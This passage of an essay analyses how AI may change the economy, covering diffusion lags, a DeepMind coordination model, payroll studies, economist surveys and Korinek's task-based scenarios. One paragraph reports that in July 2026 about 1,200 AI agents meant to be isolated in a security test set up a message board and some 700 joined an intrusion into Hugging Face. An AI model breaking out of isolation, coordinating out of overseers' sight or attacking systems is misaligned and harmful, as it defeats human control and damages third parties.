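The same five premises could fit many other disasters, and Cochrane thinks the public has heard them before. He lists overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear power and climate change, and jokes that every five years there must be a new threat "just over the horizon." Climate change is a weak example, since scientists have measured the warming, but overpopulation is a fair one. Many well-informed people feared it, and that fear contributed to China's one-child policy, which did enormous harm. Its makers could claim a serious risk, a long lead time and the danger of waiting, but they badly underestimated the harm the policy would do. A government that uses this argument therefore has to examine the harm its precautions could do as carefully as the threat.

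Other limits come from the premises themselves. The estimated chance of the shock has to rest on evidence, and the response should be in proportion to that chance. Governments can't rule out a large asteroid impact, so they pay for telescopes to look for asteroids, but they don't move cities underground. The amount of warning also matters. When a country's birth rate falls, it has about 20 years before fewer young people start work, so it can act on a count of births rather than a forecast. Money and political attention are also limited, so each precaution has to compete with others. Measures that would also help in a recession or a pandemic have an advantage because the case for them doesn't depend on AI alone.

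A harder objection is that the same argument could have been made decades ago. In the 1972 poll, 27% of computer scientists expected human-level computing within 20 years. A government could have accepted all five premises then, and it would still be waiting 54 years later. If we treat that 27% as a probability and spread it evenly over the 20 years, the chance of arrival within the first five was about 7%. Ord's forecast implies about three times that chance for the five years from March 2026, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives only about 3%, which would make preparing less urgent now than it was in 1972.

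A sensible government in 1972 might have paid a few people to study the question and made its benefits system easier to expand, but it would have been wrong to rebuild its schools for a world without work. The same premises can justify such modest steps for decades without ever justifying drastic ones. They also continue to hold each year that human-level AI fails to arrive, because its date remains just as uncertain. Korinek proposes that teams of experts regularly revise the probabilities of his scenarios, which would partly address this problem if governments were willing to scale back preparations when the chance of an early date falls.

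## How long the economy takes to change, and what the data show so far

Cochrane's advice to react in real time is safe only if years pass between AI becoming able to do the work and the economy changing. Serious estimates of this diffusion lag range from under three years to a couple of decades.

### Why it might take decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades." The word doesn't imply that AI is a minor invention, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The timescale is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

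"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use the products, and diffusion happens slowly as workplaces, laws and habits adjust to them.

Invention is slow wherever it needs lessons from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, while Waymo's cars took about two decades because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads. Products are also slow to develop because they have to be reliable as well as clever. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in practice it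 missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. After a few experiences like that, hospitals adopt the next tool cautiously.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of the last stage on the history of electrification. Electric motors did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

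Early figures on generative AI fit this account. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. *Lab vs. Life* reports an estimated productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it:

productivity gain ≈ share of hours with AI × time saved per hour

At that rate of saving, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Better models increase the time saved per hour of use, but only changes in how people work can increase the share of hours they spend using AI.

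Narayanan has not shortened his estimate since. In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the economic potential of AI already exists and the barriers lie outside the laboratory: unreliable agents, old software, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. He expects people to remove these barriers over "a couple of decades," even if models stop improving.

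His team also measured reliability separately from accuracy. Ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and one that fails at random on 30% of them, but a firm can safely hand over work only to the first. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Parts of Narayanan's keynote are already out of date. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity, except perhaps in a few narrow domains, and four months later AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis. His argument about the lag doesn't depend on models being uncreative, though, since a licensing board can take just as long to approve a brilliant system as a mediocre one. He also makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself,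 though he doubts even this would quickly put people out of work. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes that exception more important than it was in July.

### AI that can install itself

Scott Alexander draws on similar history but expects a shorter lag. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

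His benchmark is the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He thinks AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, and notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' revenue did at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while PCs had reached 20% after three years. But a PC was expensive, and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

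Alexander expects a shorter lag mainly because AGI could do the work needed to adopt it, which PCs couldn't. A company that bought computers also needed technicians, security experts and specialist software, and many companies didn't want to hire all those people. With AGI, a company could sign a contract one day, and the next day the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems, then plan the staff's training.

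An AI installer would still need people's permission to read patient records or approve a loan. Alexander accepts this and attributes almost all of the chance of a lag longer than ten years to regulation. But he estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI's success in lightly regulated jobs to win over regulators elsewhere. AI could also change the economy without existing firms adapting. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that new firms built around AI will take their customers, much as Uber took customers from taxi companies.

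Alexander's and Narayanan's dates are closer than they sound. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and adding his median lag gives roughly 2044, though medians of lopsided distributions don't add exactly. Narayanan's couple of decades, counted from 2026, ends at about the same time. They differ mostly on how likely a fast change is, because Alexander thinks there is a one in four chance that the lag is under three years.

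A rough calculation from Alexander's forecasts puts the chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2037 at a little over 20%, although the chance that AI could do nearly all of them by then is above 50%. The calculation assumes that the length of the lag after AGI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance of a lag under ten years together give 12.5%. AGI between 2028 and 2034, followed by a short enough lag, adds about 9%.

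### When agents can work together

Imas, Koh and Legg, researchers at Google DeepMind, think the timing depends on an ability that most benchmarks don't measure. They made the argument in an October 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, and developed it as a mathematical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Firms compete with other firms, so an AI that outperforms any single employee may still do worse than a company of employees.

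In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, and the weaker one holds it back, so they combine the two scores with a harmonic mean:

coder alone: 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

coders and writers in equal numbers: 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5

An AI that scores 3 at both tasks beats every person in the example but loses to a mixed team. They call these skills competence, and separate them from coordination, which is how well workers build on one another's output as the firm grows. People divide work more finely in a larger firm, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handoffs. If *c* is average coordination, output per worker peaks at

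best firm size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

| Coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Better competence raises a firm's output without changing its best size. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.90 adds only about ten workers to the best size, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 140. Above 1, a single AI firm can take over a market if the market is large enough. An economy could therefore look much the same through years of rapid progress and then reorganize after a small further improvement.

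The evidence on how well AI agents coordinate is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and another in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Both studies are old for this field. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated during a security test set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues rightly treat this as a breakdown of control, but it also suggests that agents can already work together in large numbers when they have a reason to.

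In the model, pay falls before employment does. When AI merely matches the average person working alone, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, because cheap copies of AI increase supply and push down the price of what people make. Imas therefore expects the effects to appear in wages first. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, wages rise until the economy is close to AGI, so economists disagree even on whether the early warning would be a rise or a fall in wages.

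Jobs can disappear in two ways. Firms that employ both people and AI may replace their specialists gradually as AI's skills improve. Or AI-only firms may become cheaper than human-only firms, in which case all 12 specialists lose their jobs at the same point. Both results assume that people won't work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. If people will accept a quarter of that amount, most stay employed, but at much lower pay.

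Imas and colleagues say these scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the formula behind the example a little "ad hoc." Their model compares one settled economy with another, without measuring the time between them. "Sudden" therefore means that a small gain in ability changes a lot, but the change could still take years. For example, an AI-only insurer that could undercut every rival would still need a license, capital and customers. The coordination argument gives more reason to expect that change will come late and with little warning, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor on how long the change would take.

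### What firms and payrolls show

*NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) summarizes a survey of firms in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI saved them a quarter of that time, they gained less than 1% of their week, which few of them would notice. The survey also mostly covers the period before coding agents became useful.

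Young workers are the main exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment by age. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older people in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. After removing changes that affected a firm's whole staff, they found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to young workers in less exposed ones. They raised this estimate to 16% in a November 2025 update.

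AI isn't the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm doesn't fully rule out these causes, because a firm that needs to save money usually stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone. But the pattern persisted when the team left out technology firms, and it was concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Pay barely changed, which is the opposite of what Imas expects, perhaps because employers find it easier to leave a vacancy open than to cut a salary.

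Research on hiring at firms that adopt AI provides similar evidence. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. However, firms that advertise such jobs are unusual, and some may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

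Two other studies found almost nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%. At Yale University's Budget Lab, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues have tracked the mix of occupations in the US since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They use an index that gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix:

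index = ½ × sum of the changes in each occupation's share, ignoring signs

In October 2025, researchers reported that the mix of jobs people hold was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

These results are compatible. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. If their employment falls by 16%, only about 0.3% of all jobs disappear, which a national index can easily miss. The Budget Lab's index would also miss a fall in pay, since it counts only people. All these studies rely mainly on data from 2025 or earlier, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still reports only "signs" of harm to the youngest workers in exposed jobs and calls the evidence on productivity across the economy early and mixed.

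### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI agents early, so their work gives the best preview of what happens when AI becomes good at part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per person doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. But the order gave developers a reason to split one change into two, so the true gain was probably smaller.

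Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Narayanan's account of the job predicts a gap of about this size. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing, connecting it to customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. He thinks the middle part was only about a third of the work, and that AI compresses little else. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast, the time needed for a release falls to

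2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8 = 0.79

of what it was, so the same staff can produce 27% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, they could produce only 50% more. The close match with 30% is partly luck, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, but it shows how an enormous gain in one task can shrink to a modest one in the finished product.

The limit holds only while people do the other two-thirds of the work. If agents learn to interview customers and test one another's work, the next improvement could have a much larger effect than the first. If the remaining parts also became 2.8 times faster, output would nearly triple. This is a simpler version of the coordination argument, and it doesn't require giant AI firms.

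Higher output per engineer need not mean fewer engineers. Narayanan points out that many earlier tools made programmers almost ten times as productive, yet their number grew about 10,000-fold because cheaper software created demand for much more of it. His most surprising case is translators, whose employment has stayed roughly stable although AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* likewise suggests that AI may take over many tasks without eliminating the jobs they belong to. However, the flat download figures suggest that customers may not want all the extra software.

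### The national figures

The American economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range for the past two years. We would expect strong growth with unremarkable productivity if AI affected the economy mostly through spending on it, because building a data center adds to output during construction whether or not the data center proves useful.

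One defense of AI's importance is the productivity J-curve, which Ma (2026) explains as the idea that technologies like AI require heavy investment first and bring benefits later. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units. The firm assigns five of them to reorganize the work around AI, and output falls to 95. Two years later, the 100 employees make 115. The statistics show a 5% fall followed by a 21% rise, although the firm was building something valuable throughout. The idea is sound, but it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure as the bottom of the J. It becomes harder to believe if firms that finished reorganizing years ago have seen no larger gains than other firms.

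Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, points out that strong output can also be ambiguous. When AI adoption speeds up, it may mean that AI has raised what the economy can produce, or that the economy is overheating. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are consistent with both explanations. If AI has raised capacity, growth can continue without much inflation; otherwise, prices should rise faster.

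The division of income has changed more visibly. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A falling share is an early sign in many models of automation, but a small difference in growth rates is enough to produce one. If pay starts at 50% of national income and grows by 4% while total income grows by 4.8%, its share falls to 49.6% without any layoffs or wage cuts. The share had also been declining for decades before ChatGPT, for reasons that economists say include foreign competition and the power of large firms. The current boom may lower it further simply because chipmakers earn huge profits with few employees. Whatever the cause, a falling share means less revenue for a government that relies on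 payroll taxes.

Unemployment is likely to be a late signal. A graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed, and neither does a translator who keeps working for half the pay. The monthly survey is also too small to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point, which is within its sampling error. In the mildest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), unemployment rises by only that much by 2030.

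The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures for signs of explosive growth. As of July 1, 2026, its researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation."

### How reassuring calm data are

Economic data showing little disruption so far are consistent with at least three possibilities. Large effects may be coming, but most of them decades from now. The effect may be small because AI speeds up tasks that were never what held firms back. Or a sudden change may still come once agents become reliable or learn to coordinate. Only the second possibility would weaken the case for preparing, but it would also mean smaller economic benefits from AI.

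A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the data. Suppose we began with equal confidence in these three futures and in a fourth, in which large and steady disruption is already under way. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of data this calm | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| Small effect | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| Sudden change still to come | 25% | 80% | 28% |
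| Steady disruption already under way | 25% | 20% | 7% |

The data are strong evidence that mass displacement has not begun. They hardly distinguish among the other three possibilities, since we would expect a quiet 2026 under each. The calm supports Smith's case against rushing into large interventions, but it can't show that employment will hold up in 2031. Someone who thinks sudden change is unlikely can take more comfort from it, because gradual disruption would leave time to notice the problem and act, if the government responds quickly.

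More months of the same national figures would add little, but other observations could separate the explanations.

| What to watch | If the lag is long | If the effect is small | If a sudden change is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that have fully reorganized around AI | Pull well ahead of rivals | Do little better than rivals | Pull ahead only once agents can run whole processes |
| Share of working hours with AI | Low and rising slowly | High, with little extra output | Could be low until shortly before |
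| Teams of agents | Work in tests but spread slowly | Remain unreliable | Get steadily better as they grow |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Weakens, then older workers follow over many years | Recovers when the wider economy does | May give no clear signal |

The most useful indicator is the performance of firms that have already reorganized around AI, because the rest of the economy might later come to resemble them. If a few such insurers or law firms deliver the same service with a fifth of the staff, national figures show little change only because their rivals haven't caught up yet. If such firms keep failing, or quietly hire people back, the case that AI will have only a small economic effect becomes much stronger. Governments could find out fairly cheaply by asking firms how many hours staff spend with AI and what they have reorganized, instead of only whether they use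 it. Testing teams of AI agents might also give some warning of a sudden change, which payroll data can't do if jobs disappear only after a threshold is crossed.

### Disruption before human-level AI

Economic change can begin before AGI, because the lag between AI capability and its economic effects starts at a different time for each occupation. An employer can automate a call center without an AI that can also practice law, so the lag for that occupation starts when AI can handle the calls, even if AI that can do 90% of knowledge work is still 15 years away.

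Suppose AI can resolve 60% of the calls at a call center with 1,000 employees. If the number of calls stays the same, the center needs only 400 people. Keeping all 1,000 busy would take 2.5 times as many calls, and few customers will phone their bank that much more because calls cost the bank less to answer. Demand for software or translation can grow that much, which is why Narayanan's examples are encouraging for programmers and translators but not for everyone. The US has nearly 3 million customer service representatives, so losing 60% of those jobs would remove about 1% of the country's employment. An economy can absorb that over 15 years, but even without AGI, it would be a serious disruption if several such occupations shrank this much within two or three years.

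The DeepMind model gives a similar result. In the path where all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once, AI scores 4 at both coding and writing, less than half of what the human specialists score at their own trade, and is worse at coordinating than the best human coordinators. It replaces the specialists because people can copy it cheaply and, unlike any one person, it has no very weak skill. If AGI is defined as AI that matches the best professionals, the disruption in this example comes before AGI.

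AI could also disrupt the economy by turning out less useful than expected. Part of this year's growth comes from spending on data centers. If investors lose confidence in the returns, construction crews, suppliers, and software firms that borrowed to expand will lose work in the same months. A finance ministry would then face rising unemployment and falling tax revenue, and it would need many of the same unemployment benefits as if AI had succeeded.

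## How large the disruption would be on each path

A finance ministry that knew when human-level AI would arrive would still not know how many people would lose work because of it. Two research projects from 2026 estimate the possible effects. One is a long survey of economists and other forecasters, and the other is a model that calculates wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI. Their estimates for very capable AI range from a boom like the one after the Second World War to the loss of more than a fifth of office and professional jobs in under four years.

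### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers.

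Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best describe AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

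On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These figures are probably already too cautious. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, twice the median in the main survey. Since then, AI has come close to meeting the moderate scenario's standard for programming, four years early. But the rapid scenario also requires very good robots, so fast progress on computer-based tasks would not be enough.

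These are the economists' median forecasts. The "overall" columns give what they expect after weighing all three scenarios.

| | Recent | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
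| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Labor share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The abstract's figure of "around 4%" growth under rapid progress combines forecasts from economists and AI experts. The AI experts' median for 2050 is 5.3%.

The economists expect AI to improve a great deal and the economy to change only a little. They mostly cite slow adoption, an aging population, trade conflicts and shortages of power and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

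The unemployment forecasts look mild partly because they exclude people who have stopped looking for work, so labor force participation is a better measure of lasting job loss. The economists expect participation in 2050 to be 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. In a population of 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

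The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary by the survey's organizers, compares these medians with the past. The richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, and labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. But the economists' forecasts range widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full probability distributions, they got about a one in seven chance under rapid progress that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force in 2050, which would be unprecedented in the United States.

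### What the experts disagree about

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of very capable AI by 2030, and Paul thinks there is a 10% chance. Ruth expects such AI to eliminate 2% of jobs, while Paul expects it to eliminate 20%. Neither expects any losses without it. Their expected losses are:

Ruth: 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of jobs

Paul: 0.1 × 20% = 2% of jobs

If Paul accepts Ruth's 30%, his expected loss rises to 6% and they move further apart. If he instead accepts her view of what AI would do to jobs, his figure falls to 0.2% and they nearly agree. They disagree mainly about economics, though they may seem to be arguing about AI timelines.

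Karger and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the real forecasts. They divided the total variance of the economists' answers into four parts.

| Source of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, given how capable AI is | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given how capable AI is | 16.1% | 39.7% |
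| Each economist's own uncertainty about how capable AI will be | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how capable AI will be | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for roughly 50 times as much of the variance in growth forecasts as disagreement about its abilities. The AI experts are even more divided over the effects, and this disagreement accounts for 62% of the variance in their participation forecasts for 2050.

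The figure for disagreement about AI is so small partly because most of these economists think AI matters little for growth by 2030. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, then raising its probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 points to the forecast. The same change would raise the forecast much more for someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 15%. Respondents may also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be about AI. Because the scenarios stop at 2030, the analysis can't measure disagreement over whether human-level AI will come in 2035 or 2060.

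Tom Cunningham, an organizer of "We Must Act Now," had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues think the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI, in which case both findings could be right.

The most useful result for a finance ministry may be that it would be less sure about growth if it knew that AI progress would be rapid. The standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecast for 2030 is 1.5 percentage points, and it would rise to 2.0 with that knowledge.

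### From tasks to unemployment

Korinek and colleagues' model, released in September 2026, starts with the tasks people do at work. Anthropic's institute published it, two of its authors work for the company, and some of its inputs come from data on how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues state in the paper that the views are their own. They describe three scenarios for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and coauthor, calls the scenarios "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

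The model divides workers into two groups. AI directly affects those in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62% of workers. It affects everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers, only indirectly.

The middle scenario, called substantial, shows how the calculation works. By 2030 AI can help with or take over 30% of all the tasks in the economy, and people use it 40% of the time on those tasks. AI is therefore involved in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all work. It makes that work 57% more productive, which is 0.45 on the logarithmic scale that economists use for large changes. Labor accounts for 60% of costs, so the gain for the whole economy is

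0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%.

Workers and the owners of capital share that gain:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital.

New computers and buildings take time to build, so their rental price rises by nearly 5% and wages rise by only about 2%. If firms could get all the computers and buildings they wanted at the old price, the whole gain would go to workers, and wages would rise by 5.4%.

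The next effect is displacement. AI does three quarters of the 12% of tasks it performs without a worker, and for every four tasks it automates, one new task appears for people. The net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or roughly 7% of the tasks people used to do. If the same workforce spreads over the remaining tasks, the occupations where AI does none of the work end up with about 7% more workers. The additional workers come from the cognitive occupations, which shrink by only 4% or 5% because they are the larger group.

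Moving takes time, and the model counts the people in between month by month:

unemployed next month = unemployed now + people who leave or lose jobs − people who find jobs.

An accountant who applies for work as an electrician is much less likely to be hired than someone from the trade. In the model, such a search is 17% as effective in normal times as one in the person's own field, and even less effective in the harsher scenarios. Employers are also slow to cut pay, so they lay off some people who would have kept their jobs at a lower wage.

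| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
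| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
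| Unemployment, everyone | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios end up so far apart because their assumptions are multiplied together. AI's reach, use and productivity gain are each about two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as large. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so it will be hard to tell from the next year's economic data which scenario is under way.

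The extreme scenario's 15% is growth in a single year, while the survey's forecasts are five-year averages. Averaged over five years, growth is about 7.6% in the extreme scenario and 3.6% in the substantial one. The economists' 3.3% under rapid progress is therefore close to the substantial scenario, even though the survey's rapid scenario includes more capable AI as well as robots. The economists expect people to use AI widely, for 24% of working hours by 2030, so they must think each hour of use will do much less to replace workers or raise output than the extreme scenario assumes.

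Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults questions about AI and ran the answers through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI.

### Who bears the loss

In the extreme scenario, total income from work is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. Owners of capital receive all of the extra income. Within the workforce, cognitive occupations lose 31% of their total pay, and the other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. The economy's gain is almost three times that loss, so it would be large enough to cover it.

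A government can't assume that a large disruption will come with enough growth to pay for it, and workers' losses could be harder to compensate if AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues tried a case in which AI is only as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but automation is as aggressive as in the extreme one and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also examines different combinations of faster growth, job displacement and a larger share for capital.

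Even with the same technology, unemployment depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. The main version of the extreme scenario assumes that each year cognitive workers' wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed. If pay adjusts at once, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their wages are 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly moves, 24% of them are unemployed.

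The model leaves out several things that would make matters worse. In the model, reduced spending by people who lose their jobs doesn't put others out of work, and no financial crisis occurs. An office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies of real layoffs find that people who are rehired typically earn 10% to 20% less than before. The model also doesn't simulate AI improving itself, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attributes the extreme scenario to AI that is likely doing so. The productivity assumptions account for that possibility instead.

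### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Average wages rise in all three scenarios, even the extreme one. A hypothetical economy shows how average wages can keep rising and then collapse, as they do in Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model.

Suppose 100 people make a single kind of product. Each unit is worth $1,000 and takes ten different tasks to make, and a person or a machine can do one task a day. There are 10,000 machines, but at first they can't do any of the tasks.

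| Tasks only people can do | Products per day | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $100 |
| 5 | 20 | $200 |
| 2 | 50 | $500 |
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 0 | 1,010 | $100 |

While any task still needs a person, the number of workers limits production. Machines are so plentiful that using one costs almost nothing, so nearly all the income goes to workers, and their pay rises with each task they can hand over to machines. Once machines can do the last task, production jumps tenfold, but a worker adds no more than one extra machine would. Pay falls by 90%, back to where it started. In a real economy, pay could fall further, because production also needs land and energy, and their owners could charge more as machines multiplied.

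Pay can also fall early. If there were only 100 machines, it would drop back to $100 as soon as fewer than five tasks were left for people, because there would be too few machines for all the other tasks. People would go back to doing some of those tasks, and their work would again be worth no more than a machine's. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Anthropic summarizes their result in a policy paper as output doubling while wages collapse, which leaves out the initial rise in wages.

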